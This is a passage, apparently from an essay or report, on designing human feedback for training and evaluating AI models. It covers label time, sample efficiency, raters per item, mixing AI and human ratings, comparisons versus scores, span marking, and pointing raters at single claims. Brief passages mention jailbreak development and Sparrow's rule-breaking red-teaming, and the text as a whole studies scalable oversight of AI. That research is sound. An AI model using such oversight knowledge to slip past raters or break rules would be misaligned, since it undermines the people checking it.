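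Quick labels can also be reliable but incomplete. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers specialists who can't name the right option but can rule out a wrong one in their own field. Suppose a question has K options, an AI answers correctly with probability A, and the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. Estimating A with the same precision then takes (K − 2 + A)/A of these labels for every full label. With four options and an AI that is right 80% of the time, that is 3.5 labels, so ruling out an option saves time only if it takes less than two sevenths as long as finding the answer.

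### Why better learners may need slower labels

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris connects the per-action budget (the labour available per action) to sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each example. If 1,000 hours have to cover 10,000 training labels, each label gets six minutes. If a more sample-efficient model needs only 200 labels, each can get five hours, enough for a reviewer to find software problems that nobody would notice in six minutes.

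Shlegeris thinks people often neglect this possibility. He suggests imagining researchers who can produce a few labels themselves, but only slowly and with difficulty. Developing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) is similar, because each one takes researchers quite a while.

Mallen and Belrose found what they call weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels. On MMLU, even 1,024 correct answers didn't reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, whereas 256 elicited most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten, although its earlier training may have made this test especially easy for it. Shlegeris, however, was asking about reinforcement learning, where a model may have to discover good behaviour as well as recognise it.

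Sample efficiency helps only with training. If a reviewer has to stop a deployed agent from doing harm, judging 200 of its 10,000 actions very carefully leaves the other 9,800 unchecked. The time available for each action then depends on how many actions need a human check, and the way to increase that time is to filter out the safe actions first.

### Slow labels and scarce labels

If a project can't afford enough labels, more money can raise its throughput. But money can't always reduce latency, the delay before each label arrives, which Shlegeris also warns about. If each label takes two hours, 120 raters working in parallel produce one label a minute on average, but each label still arrives two hours after its rater starts, however many raters the project hires.

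Suppose a developer alternates twenty times between collecting labels and updating the model. If there are enough raters to judge each round in parallel, five-minute labels cause 100 minutes of waiting in total, while two-hour labels cause 40 hours. The wait also makes it harder to choose good questions. Mallen and Belrose tried using the costly labels on the questions where the model was least certain after training on cheap ones. This gave 79% accuracy instead of 77% at $257, a difference within the margin of error, and training had to stop while the labels came in. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) collects labels in batches of 50 because choosing each question after seeing the previous answer is often impractical. Bigger batches mean fewer waits, but the developer then chooses more of the questions before seeing how the latest labels changed the model.

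### More raters or more items

A project can also spend its extra minutes on a second or third rater for the same item. For training data with right and wrong answers, one rater per item is usually better, because labels on the same question partly repeat each other and extra votes don't remove systematic error. A project that wants a majority of three needs to add the third rater only when the first two disagree. This gives the same verdicts as always using three raters, though the disputed ones arrive later. If raters are right 70% of the time, it takes an average of 2.42 labels per item instead of 3.

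The answer can differ when the labels are used to compare two AI models. In *Forest vs Tree*, a study by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated such comparisons using patterns from real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. They varied the number of items and the number of raters per item within budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, and looked for the smallest budget that could show a statistically significant difference between a better and a worse model.

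When models were scored by how often they matched the majority answer, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five cases. The fifth had twelve answer options and needed 100 raters per item. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings in total, the better model scored higher 86% of the time with one rater on each of 2,500 items. This fell to 56% with 25 raters on each of 100 items, and to 23% with 250 raters on each of ten items. Collecting more votes per item improves the worse model's answers too, which narrows the gap between the models, and using fewer items makes the result more erratic.

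For scores that compare the whole spread of answers, such as whether 55% or 95% of people call a comment toxic, the best number was between 40 and 240 raters per item. These scores needed no more ratings in total than scores based on the majority answer, and usually fewer (250 to 1,000, compared with 250 to 2,500).

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. This is good advice for measuring the range of opinion, but for matching a majority vote they too recommend more items. The same distinction may explain two results that seem to conflict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*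 (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results easier to reproduce. But the ranking study had only three ratings per item, so it couldn't have detected a benefit from dozens.

Raters' personal habits, such as being harsh on every item, raise the best number of raters further. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for these habits raised it from 40 to 100 on the chatbot data and from 9 to 20 on the toxic comments. All the figures for large numbers of raters come from simulations. Pandita and colleagues couldn't afford to collect new ratings to test their figures, and they made the worse model by adding random noise, whereas real models often have consistent faults.

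### Mixing AI and human ratings

An AI rater can judge everything cheaply while people check some of its work. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate how much people should check when the aim is to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer one model to another. Let G be the AI's rating of an item, H the human rating, and π the probability that the item goes to a person. The estimate is the average, over all items, of

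G + (H − G) × ξ / π,

where ξ is 1 if a person rated the item and 0 if not. For most items, this is just the AI's rating. When a person has rated the item too, the formula adds the difference between the two ratings, scaled up to stand for the items nobody checked. If people see one item in ten, each correction counts ten times. The corrections cancel the AI's bias on average, however large it is, but they leave in any bias that the people have.

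If every item has the same chance of going to a person, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to set

π = √[(c_G / c_H) × M / (V − M)],

where c_G and c_H are the costs of an AI and a human rating, M is the average squared difference between them, and V is the variance of the human ratings. Once M is nearly as large as V, the AI rater is no help and people should rate everything.

Suppose an AI rating costs a hundredth of a human one and the answers are evenly split between yes and no. If the AI agrees with people 90% of the time, people should rate about 8% of the items, which gives the same precision as using people alone at half the cost. At 80% agreement, people should rate 20% of the items and the saving falls to 12%. At 75% there is no saving. The AI saves more if it gives well-calibrated probabilities instead of a flat yes or no. At 80% agreement, reporting probabilities of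 80% and 20% raises the saving from 12% to about 26%.

The project can save more by sending people the items that the AI is likely to get wrong. The best probability of sending an item to a person is proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error, up to a maximum of 1, so questions with four times the expected squared error should go to people twice as often, until they reach that maximum. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this rule to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, and needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 0.05. However, the expensive rater in that test was another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a question-answering task with human labels, combining human and AI labels still helped, but choosing items by the AI's uncertainty was little better than choosing them at random, because the AI's stated uncertainty hardly varied.

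Training data needs a different method, since the developer wants a good reward model and not an accurate average. In *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), researchers at Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, used features such as prompt length and the similarity of the two answers to predict which mixture of human and GPT-4 labels would train the best reward model. On their MultiPref dataset, a reward model trained on a mixture with about 37% human labels scored higher on RewardBench than one trained on human labels alone. According to Liu and colleagues, gains above a score of about 80 on RewardBench often fail to carry over to other tests.

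People's labels helped most on requests of moderate complexity. Miranda suggests that simple requests may not need a person and that the most complex may be as hard for people as for the AI. A person with two minutes per question may therefore struggle with the questions that are hardest for the AI, so the project should either allow much more time for them or leave them out.

### Written rules as stored expert time

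Experts can also write rules once for raters to reuse, as Irving suggested for Sparrow. People from a particular background can do the same. Irving gave Clearer Thinking the example of a rater deciding whether an AI should have objected to eating dogs. Someone from a culture where people eat dogs has written a note saying so, which the rater sees when the question comes up and can apply even if they dislike the idea.

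If experts spend 40 hours on a set of rules and raters use it for 10,000 labels, writing the rules takes about 14 seconds per label. If raters spend 30 seconds reading the rules for each label, they spend 83 hours in total, about twice as long as the experts did. Paying experts to shorten the rules is therefore worthwhile, as is building an interface that shows only the rule that applies.

There is little direct evidence on how much rules improve labels. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators notes that included guidelines for each pair, but AI models wrote the guidelines, and the gain was small enough to be partly due to chance. There is stronger evidence for their reuse of careful human labels. When they showed AI judges up to eight similar pairs that people had already labelled, the judges' agreement with the project's own careful labels rose from 87% to 93% on objective questions and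 from 77% to 84% on subjective ones. This means the judges got better at reproducing those labels, including any mistakes in them.

A bad rule can do more harm than a bad label because it makes all raters repeat the same mistake, when they might otherwise have made scattered ones. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences. Before using a rule widely, a designer should test raters with and without it on questions with known answers, and ask the experts to review any questions where the rule made the answers worse.

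### Choosing the time per label

The designer can begin by ruling out times that won't work. The available hours divided by the smallest useful number of labels gives the longest affordable time per label, and the training schedule may set a lower limit. Within that range, the following facts about the task matter most:

| | Favours slow labels | Favours quick labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Still rising after ten minutes | Flat after a minute or two |
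| Mistakes made in a hurry | Fall on the same questions, and more time corrects them | Scatter across questions |
| The model in training | Learns from a few examples | Needs many varied examples |
| Fixed time per label | Long, for example because of set-up | Short |
| Use of the label | Testing a model or an AI judge, or approving a risky action | Bulk training data |
| Cost of waiting | Low, because the project collects its data once | High, because training or an agent stops until the label arrives |

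If these facts favor different choices, a team can run a pilot to decide. With 200 rater hours for each option, it could collect 6,000 two-minute labels, 1,200 ten-minute labels, or a mixture of 3,000 quick and 600 slow ones. It would then train a reward model on each set and compare the three models on separate test labels that raters spent far more time on. It should also train a fourth model on a random half of the 6,000 quick labels. If that model is almost as good as the one trained on all 6,000, more quick labels would add little, and further hours should go to slow ones. If it is clearly worse, more quick labels may still be the better use of rater time.

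The pilot may also show that ten-minute labels are no more accurate than two-minute ones and that both are too inaccurate to use. In that case the designer should stop adjusting the time and change what raters judge or what they see.

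## Choosing what to ask the rater for

Raters usually say which of two answers is better. A designer could also ask them to rank several answers, score an answer out of seven, write a better answer, correct a faulty one, mark good and bad passages, or give reasons. By 2023, a common view in the field was that these forms trade off information against effort, and that better methods could ease the trade-off but not remove it. Picking one of two answers is quick but doesn't show why the rater preferred that answer or by how much. A score or a correction gives the developer more information but takes the rater more effort.

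The view is right about only some forms. It leaves out reading, which raters have to do whatever the question is and which often takes longer than answering.

### Sharing one reading among several answers

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 at OpenAI to summarise novels, with raters working on one passage of a book at a time. They estimated that a rater took 2.5 minutes to read the passage, 4 minutes to write a summary of it, and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries written by the model. Including the reading, a comparison takes 4 minutes and a written summary 6.5, so comparing is 1.6 times as fast as writing. It would be 2.7 times as fast if raters didn't have to read the passage first.

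Wu and colleagues reduced the time per comparison by asking for three comparisons after each reading. Each comparison then included about 0.8 minutes of reading time and was expected to take 2.3 minutes in total, but it took only 1.8. They think this is because raters usually compared every pairing of the same three summaries, so they had three summaries to read instead of six. The team also tried asking for several written summaries of different lengths after one reading, but soon stopped because the summaries were so similar.

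Three comparisons among summaries A, B and C carry at most log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, even from a rater who never makes a mistake, because three summaries have only six possible orders. The total is less than three bits because one answer can follow from the other two. If the rater prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Asking for all three is still a good use of time, because the set takes 5.4 minutes and so yields up to 0.48 bits a minute, compared with at most 0.25 when the rater does the reading for just one comparison.

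The same reasoning applies to longer rankings. Ranking k answers gives at most log₂(k!) bits, where k! is the number of possible orders:

| Answers ranked | Pairs that follow | Most bits in total | Most bits per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.58 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.58 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.91 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 28 | 15.30 | 0.55 |

Longer rankings give fewer bits per pair but more bits per answer read, so they are efficient in theory. In practice, raters have to keep all the answers in mind at once, and much of the extra information may be about small differences, such as whether the sixth-best answer beats the seventh. Allowing ties means raters don't have to invent an order for answers that are nearly equal. In *EditScore* (2025), experts who ranked five edited images could put images of similar quality in the same tier. A ranking with one image on top, two in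 the middle and two at the bottom gives eight ordered pairs instead of ten, because two pairs are tied.

By this measure, a written summary carries far more information than any ranking. Wu and colleagues put it at potentially thousands of bits, against less than one for a comparison. But most of those bits describe the choice of words, which a model may not need to learn. In their experiments, a model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. At the times above, the mixed set takes about 690 rater hours to produce, and the written summaries alone take about 1,080. A model trained on 10,000 of each (about 1,380 hours) clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries (about 2,170 hours). Written summaries helped get the model started, but after that an hour of comparing improved it more than an hour of writing.

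### Scores or comparisons

Many people find it easier to compare two items than to decide what "four out of five" means. But they also have to read a second item, so a comparison is faster than a score only if it saves more deciding time than that extra reading takes.

The available timings suggest that whether comparing is faster than scoring depends on how long the items take to read or view. Web pages take a while to read, and Hui and Berberich's workers took about 40% longer to compare two than to grade one. Image captions are very short, and the difference was small in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Eight people answered ten questions of each kind, taking 10.2 seconds to score a caption and 9.5 to compare two. The difference wasn't significant, and when both captions described the same image, only four of the eight people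 were faster at comparing. Minni and colleagues also cite a study of paintings in which scoring took 27 seconds and comparing took 10. People can take in a painting at a glance, so they presumably spend most of the scoring time settling on a number.

They conclude that comparisons are also more reliable. When they converted the scores into pairwise comparisons, raters agreed on 85% of them. Raters who compared captions directly agreed 95% of the time when the captions belonged to different images and 90% when they belonged to the same image. Some of this advantage probably comes from easier questions, since the captions compared across images differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale, a gap almost anyone can see.

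Scores also provide more comparisons per rating, because ten scored captions form up to 45 pairs, while ten direct comparisons cover only ten. When Minni and colleagues trained one model on scores and another on the same number of comparisons, the model trained on comparisons ranked new captions almost as well. However, they derived these comparisons from averages of several people's scores, which makes them less noisy than comparisons made directly by raters. Wu and colleagues had both scores and comparisons from raters, and a reward model trained on scores from one to seven was about as accurate as their usual model trained on comparisons.

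There is no strong case for always preferring comparisons or always preferring scores. Wu and colleagues collected both by asking raters for an overall score whenever they compared summaries. This seems sensible when the reading is long, because a score then adds relatively little time and can show that both answers are bad, which a comparison alone can't.

### Corrections that the model completes

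Correcting an answer by hand takes a lot of effort. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that leaves most of the rewriting to the model. The rater reads until the first wrong word, then picks a replacement from the model's alternatives or types one. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the correction. The rater repeats this until the answer is good enough.

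Three raters each used this tool, ordinary editing, and a ranking of four answers, on different prompts from a set of 21 that asked for descriptions of images:

| | Rank four answers | Edit one answer by hand | Correct and let the model continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per prompt | 684 s | 711 s | 516 s |
| Median time per prompt | 336 s | 681 s | 330 s |
| Training pairs per prompt | 6 | 0.95 | 7.43 |
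| Prompts that ended with a usable answer | 11 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Workload reported by raters (0 to 10) | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

The new tool is faster than hand editing partly because raters don't have to fix repeated errors. If the model misidentifies an object early on, a rater who edits by hand has to correct every later mention, but a rater using the tool corrects only the first. The median time for ranking was about the same as for correcting, but the mean was a third higher because some prompts produced four long answers that took a very long time to compare. One rater said ranking "forced me to hold a very long context in mind".

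This was a small trial run by the makers of the tool. Each method used different software, so Yang and colleagues can't separate the effect of the type of feedback from the effect of the interface. A gap of a few seconds between medians from 21 prompts is weak evidence. The difference in usable answers is more convincing. Raters who rank answers can only pick the best one the model has already written, and nearly half the time that answer wasn't good enough.

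### Marking passages

A rater who has read two long answers carefully enough to choose between them has usually noticed what is wrong with each. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked four raters to record what they noticed as they compared pairs of answers to difficult questions about a document. The raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds on average, compared with 419 for the choice alone.

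Raters took only 36 seconds longer, yet they marked about five passages per answer, nearly all of which they disliked, and ticked about four reasons for each passage. That is roughly ten highlights and forty ticks per pair of answers. If all of this were extra work, each tick would have taken less than a second, so much of the marking must have replaced thinking that raters would otherwise have done silently. CH-Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the plain choice already required careful reading and an implicit weighing of reasons. They left out unusually long times to reduce the effect of breaks, but this may also have excluded some slow marking.

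An AI model then turned the marks into training data by rewriting each answer in steps, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each version formed a training pair with the one before it. With an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, two answers give 9.4 such pairs. The rater's choice between the two answers adds another, for a total of 10.4 pairs, compared with one pair when the rater only makes that choice.

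Models trained on the rewritten pairs were also better. CH-Wang and colleagues had people compare the trained models' answers and expressed the results as Elo ratings. The model trained on step-by-step rewrites scored 1634 and the one trained on plain choices scored 1465, which means the first would win about 73% of comparisons between the two. The 95% interval for the gap is wide, from 4 points (51% of wins) to 247 points (81%).

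Marks don't always help. Wu and colleagues also had raters highlight errors in summaries and used the highlights for some of a reward model's initial training, but this didn't improve the model. They call this attempt very exploratory. In the later study, another model used the marks to see what to fix, so raters who marked a passage got a better version of it.

### What ten pairs from one reading are worth

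The 10.4 pairs come from one person who read the material once, so they are not independent judgements. If that person misunderstood the question, every mark may be wrong in the same way.

Survey statisticians have a formula for a related problem. If n measurements of the same quantity have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. With a correlation of 0.1, ten measurements count as about five. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as fewer than two. This is too harsh on marked passages, because a wrong date in the first paragraph and an irrelevant ending are separate facts about an answer. But it shows how quickly shared errors can use up the benefit of a large count.

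CH-Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained one model on all 1,303 step-by-step pairs and another on 277 of them chosen at random, to match the number of pairs the other methods used. The first scored 1634 and the second 1620, a gap well within the margin of error, so nearly five times as many pairs made little difference. Almost all of the improvement over plain choices came from using better pairs, in which one version differs from the other by a specific repair. The researchers "caution against simply counting pairs".

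These pairs also depend on each rewrite having improved the answer, which no rater checked. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a half-repaired answer may be worse than the original if its parts no longer fit together. Yang and colleagues' 7.43 pairs may not be independent, since they come from successive drafts of the same answer, and one rater decided when it was good enough.

A designer can repeat the test by training once on every pair and once on a single pair from each reading. If the two models perform about equally, more marks per reading add little, and the raters' time should go to new material. All pairs from one reading should go into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the test data will contain near-copies of the reward model's training examples, and the model's accuracy will look too high.

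### Reasons, ticked or spoken

Ticking reasons took little time in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, but raters in He and colleagues' study took about five times as long to explain a judgement aloud as to make it. They described how they had understood the conversation, what they thought of each answer, and how they had decided. The judgements took just under a minute, while the explanations took an average of 275 seconds for judgements of helpfulness and 308 seconds for judgements of harmlessness.

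An AI model used the explanations to help predict a rater's next choice from a few examples of that rater's earlier choices. Raters could choose either answer or neither. Adding the spoken explanations to the examples raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Using four examples instead of one raised it by 5.6 and 2.8 points respectively, averaged over all kinds of examples, and the three extra judgements took only about three minutes. Using more than four examples brought almost no further gain, so explanations may be worth collecting once additional judgements alone stop helping. Adding logs of mouse movements and clicks made the predictions worse.

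These figures measure how well a model can imitate a rater, but a rater's reason could be more useful for finding out whether the rater was right. A reviewer who reads "I chose A because B gets the dose wrong" can check the dose. He et al. also warn that an explanation given after the choice may partly be a justification the rater came up with only then.

The contrast between 9% extra time and five times as much is partly due to the method, since ticking a box while reading is quicker than going back over a finished decision and talking through it. The percentages also depend on how long the original judgement took. Thirty-six seconds of marking would have added almost two thirds to the time taken by one of He and colleagues' judgements, and five minutes of talking would add only 8% to an hour-long review.

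### Feedback while a robot works

A person rating a robot may be doing another job at the same time, so the designer also has to decide whether to ask for feedback at all. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had 44 people sort crates in a virtual workshop while a robot carried the crates around them. Participants gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot had kept enough distance. One group got a prompt after every third crate, and the other gave feedback whenever they wanted.

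Prompted people gave 9.2 answers on average, and unprompted people gave 5.2. The researchers found no clear difference in mental workload or time per answer, and conclude that prompting yields more data without extra effort. However, prompting takes more time in total because people give more answers.

Prompted answers were also less informative, since 93% of them were positive, compared with 78% of volunteered answers. At those rates, a prompted answer carries at most 0.37 bits and a volunteered one at most 0.76. The average of 9.2 prompted answers therefore carries at most 3.4 bits in total, and the average of 5.2 volunteered answers at most 4.0. Volunteered feedback was also a much better match for people's later reports of how safe they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues point out that the prompt appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood,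 and that the robots always stopped before a collision, so the distance was technically always sufficient. A better-timed prompt might do better. But if feedback is voluntary, some people may never give any.

Different forms of feedback can also be combined to fill each other's gaps. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with demonstrations, in which a person shows a robot arm how to do a task. Someone teaching it to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup gets to people. The robot's software works out which aspects the demonstrations left unclear, then shows the person two movements that differ in one of those aspects and tells them which aspect to look at. In simulations with few questions, starting from this diagnosis gave results up to 30.8% better than a standard way of choosing comparisons. The method assumes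 that the person ignores everything else when answering. If they are asked about distance but also care that one movement is less jerky, the software will wrongly record that as a preference about distance.

### Which extra questions to add

Suppose a label so far carries B bits and takes T minutes, including the reading. If there is plenty of other material to judge, an extra question that adds b bits and takes t minutes is worth asking when

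b / t > B / T.

A comparison that takes four minutes, 2.5 for reading and 1.5 for comparing, gives 0.278 bits if the rater is right 80% of the time. An extra question that takes half a minute needs to add only 0.035 bits to match that rate. A balanced yes/no question does so if the rater gets it right 61% of the time and the comparison hasn't already settled the answer. By the same standard, spoken reasons after a one-minute judgement have to add about five times as much information as the judgement itself.

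After a long reading, it is usually worth asking raters to compare a third answer with the two they have read, to say whether the best one is good enough to use, and to mark the faults they noticed. It is usually not worth asking them to write a new answer, write a second version of their own, or reconstruct how they decided. The length of the reading can change this. Wu and colleagues' raters took more than twelve hours to read a whole novel and a little over one more to summarise it, so even writing added only about a tenth to their time. On short chatbot answers, ticking a few boxes may double the time per label, and it is often better to ask only which answer the rater prefers.

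The designer should decide how training will use each answer before adding the question to the form, because even a quick answer wastes the rater's time if nobody uses it. CH-Wang and colleagues had raters mark both passages they liked and passages they disliked, but the rewriting changed only the disliked ones. The researchers wonder whether raters could have skipped marking the passages they liked. They also suggest asking for only the one or two strongest marks.

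Extra questions can also change the main judgement. A rater who has just marked six small faults in one answer and one serious fault in the other may choose the second simply because it has fewer faults. The designer can check for this by comparing the short and long forms on questions with known answers.

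## Directing the rater to one point at a time

Asking raters to mark faults or give reasons records more of what they notice, but raters in a hurry notice little. If a rater has three minutes to check an answer containing ten factual claims, each claim gets 18 seconds. In that time the rater can tell whether a claim sounds plausible but can seldom find out whether it is true. The rater could instead spend nearly all of the three minutes on the claim that most needs checking.

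In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, a 2022 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, the interviewer suggested that raters could do more work and give better ratings in return. Irving replied that this trade-off isn't the only dimension. If a correct rating depends on several aspects of an answer, "you may only need to call out one of them per particular instance".

In its simplest form, the protocol has four steps:

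1. The AI system gives its answer.
2. A designer's rule, a program or another AI picks out one point.
3. The rater reads the answer quickly for context and spends the remaining time checking that point.
4. The rater accepts the answer if the point holds up and rejects it if it doesn't.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing which point the rater should check. A designer can write rules in advance for what to look for, software can split each answer into claims and leave the rater to choose among them, or an AI can pick the point that matters most. How far a rater should trust an answer after checking one point depends heavily on which method the project uses.

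### What a good pointer is worth

Suppose exactly one of the ten claims is false, and a rater who spends t seconds on it catches the error with probability 1 − e^(−t/120). A rater who divides 180 seconds evenly among the claims spends 18 seconds on the false one and catches the error 14% of the time. A rater who spends all 180 seconds on the false claim catches the error 78% of the time.

No real pointer (whatever picks the point) will always find the false claim. If it does so with probability q and the rater checks nothing else, the rater catches the error with probability 0.78q. The pointer has to be right at least 18% of the time to beat an even reading. A random pointer is right only 10% of the time, so a rater who follows it catches the error 8% of the time, less often than with an even reading. This is because, under this formula, the first seconds spent on a claim raise the chance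 of catching an error the most, and the rater gives up those seconds on the other nine claims.

The value of a pointer also depends on the time available:

| Rater time for ten claims | Caught by even reading | Caught with all the time on the false claim | How often the pointer must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5% | 39% | 12% |
| 3 minutes | 14% | 78% | 18% |
| 10 minutes | 39% | 99% | 40% |
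| 20 minutes | 63% | almost 100% | 63% |

With twenty minutes, the rater can check every claim reasonably well, so following a pointer to a single claim is worthwhile only if the pointer is very accurate. The pointer can be less accurate when the answer is longer. If the answer has thirty claims and the rater still has three minutes, dividing the time evenly across the claims catches 5% of errors, and the pointer needs to be right only 6% of the time.

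Raters can also hedge. For ten claims and three minutes, the best time to spend on the pointer's choice is

18 + 108 ln(9q / (1 − q)) seconds,

up to the full 180, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine claims. A pointer that is right 18% of the time deserves about 90 seconds, and the rater then catches 16% of errors instead of 14%. A pointer that is right a third of the time deserves all 180. Any pointer that beats chance is thus worth something, provided the rater knows roughly how good it is.

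Directing the rater to the right claim could greatly increase the information in each label. Suppose half of all answers contain one false claim, the rest contain none, and the rater never marks a true claim as false. A label then carries about 0.07 bits if the rater spreads three minutes evenly over the answer, and about 0.58 bits, eight times as much, if the rater spends all three minutes on the right claim.

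A rater can realistically check one claim in three minutes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators checked nearly 2,000 claims at about that rate, comparing each claim with up to ten web pages that the researchers had already found. Ten claims would take half an hour, which is expensive if the rater is a specialist. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which asked legal experts to evaluate work in their field, reports typical pay of $100 to $150 an hour for the experts it recruited through a data company. At that pay, checking ten claims would cost $50 to $75, and checking one would cost $5 to $7.50.

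The formula may overestimate how many errors an even reading catches, because it gives the rater some chance of catching an error from the first second. If the rater needs a minute to find the right web page and learns nothing until then, 18 seconds per claim will catch no errors. A random pointer would catch 6%, if the same formula applies after that minute. On the other hand, the rater also has to read the answer before checking one part of it. If this takes one of the three minutes, the pointer in the original example must be right 22% of the time, instead of 18%, to match the even reading. Setting random time limits on single claims would show how the chance of catching an error actually rises with time.

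### Rules written in advance

A designer who knows how answers tend to go wrong can choose the points for raters to check before any answer exists. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) did this for DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", each short enough to understand on its own. In the usual task, a rater saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then said whether it had.

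To test whether specific rules helped, the Sparrow researchers collected 1,078 conversations. In about half, people tried to make the language model behind Sparrow break one specific rule. In the others, they tried to make it say anything harmful. New raters then judged the conversations against all the rules, including a general rule against harmful statements. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.37 on the general rule, but 0.53 when the researchers combined the specific judgements into one verdict on whether the model had broken any harm rule.

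Judging rule by rule took more effort, though. Each rater judged at most five rules per conversation, to avoid fatigue, so getting two judgments on each of 23 rules would take ten people, compared with two for one general question. Glaese and colleagues don't report times, and the extra attention could account for some of the improvement. Their usual protocol needs fewer judgments because it asks only about the rule that the person was trying to break, but this leaves the other rules unchecked in that conversation.

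Keeping the labels separate by rule also seems to help the reward model. Glaese and colleagues trained one classifier that received a rule together with the conversation, and another that only learned whether the model had broken any rule. They measured each by the probability that it would rank a conversation with a violation above one without. The rule-based classifier reached 0.85, or 0.81 with half the data, and the general one reached 0.77. Both learned from the same human judgements, so this isn't evidence that the judgements were better. The classifiers also differed in design: the first answered "yes" or "no" in words, while the second used a simple added output layer.

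A list of rules misses whatever its writers didn't foresee. In 19 of 566 conversations where people looked for harm in general, they found kinds of harm that none of the specific rules covered. Glaese and colleagues suggest keeping a general rule to discover new specific ones. But people with only the general rule also overlooked some harms. For example, they were much less likely to draw out financial advice, even though their instructions listed it as a harm.

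When people split a judgement into parts, they have to think of every part that matters, and they might not notice an omission. Irving gave an example in his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute. When two résumés are identical except for the name, employers call back the applicant with a white-sounding name more often than the one with a black-sounding name. A well-meaning panel could split its decision into questions on topics such as education and experience, and never ask whether the name was affecting its answers. Each partial judgement could then carry the same bias.

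Asking a separate question about each point doesn't guarantee that raters will check each one separately. In *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), online workers judged the overall truthfulness of statements and had to supply a web page as justification. They also rated the statements on several narrower dimensions, including correctness, on which they spent an average of only 3.0 seconds. They may have answered quickly because they could use what they had just read, or because they simply repeated their overall verdict. A designer who wants raters to check one point carefully has to set aside time for it as well as ask about it separately.

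For some tasks, it makes sense to ask about everything together. *Much Ado About Time* (2016) tested the hypothesis that workers who label videos should answer many questions about each video in one go, with 52 questions in its interface. Someone who has just watched a clip can say almost immediately whether a person in it opened a door. Directing the rater to one point at a time is more useful when each point needs its own investigation.

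### Claims listed by software

Software can pick out points from the answer itself, including ones that no rule covers. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is an interface that does this for pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 breaks every sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. A sentence saying that an actor has also written and directed two short films and is developing a feature becomes four claims. Another model estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still read the original text.

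DxHF draws on the decomposition principle, which J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues studied in 1975. People often judge a problem more accurately when they consider its parts separately than when they judge it as a whole. According to Shi and colleagues, decomposition makes people consider more factors and helps most when they are very uncertain. Combining the parts by calculation can also be more reliable than combining them mentally, but DxHF leaves out this step, and its raters still weigh the claims in their heads.

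In the main experiment, 160 people each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with ordinary text. Their choices matched the ground truth 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with ordinary text. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. When the researchers excluded cases of complete certainty, the gain in accuracy rose from 4.7 to 6.4 percentage points.

Although the gain is under five points, it doubles the information in each label, from 0.039 bits to 0.078, by the formula for balanced questions. DxHF therefore gives more bits per minute if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 18 seconds. An ordinary comparison probably does take that long, since the whole session of ten comparisons, two tutorials and a questionnaire took about half an hour.

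The experiment used only ten questions, however, and could have come out differently with ten others. The ground truth came from a public dataset of human preferences, so a "correct" choice was one that matched earlier raters, who may have been wrong. The larger gain for unsure raters is also hard to interpret, because people stated their confidence after using each interface, and the interface may have changed which cases counted as unsure.

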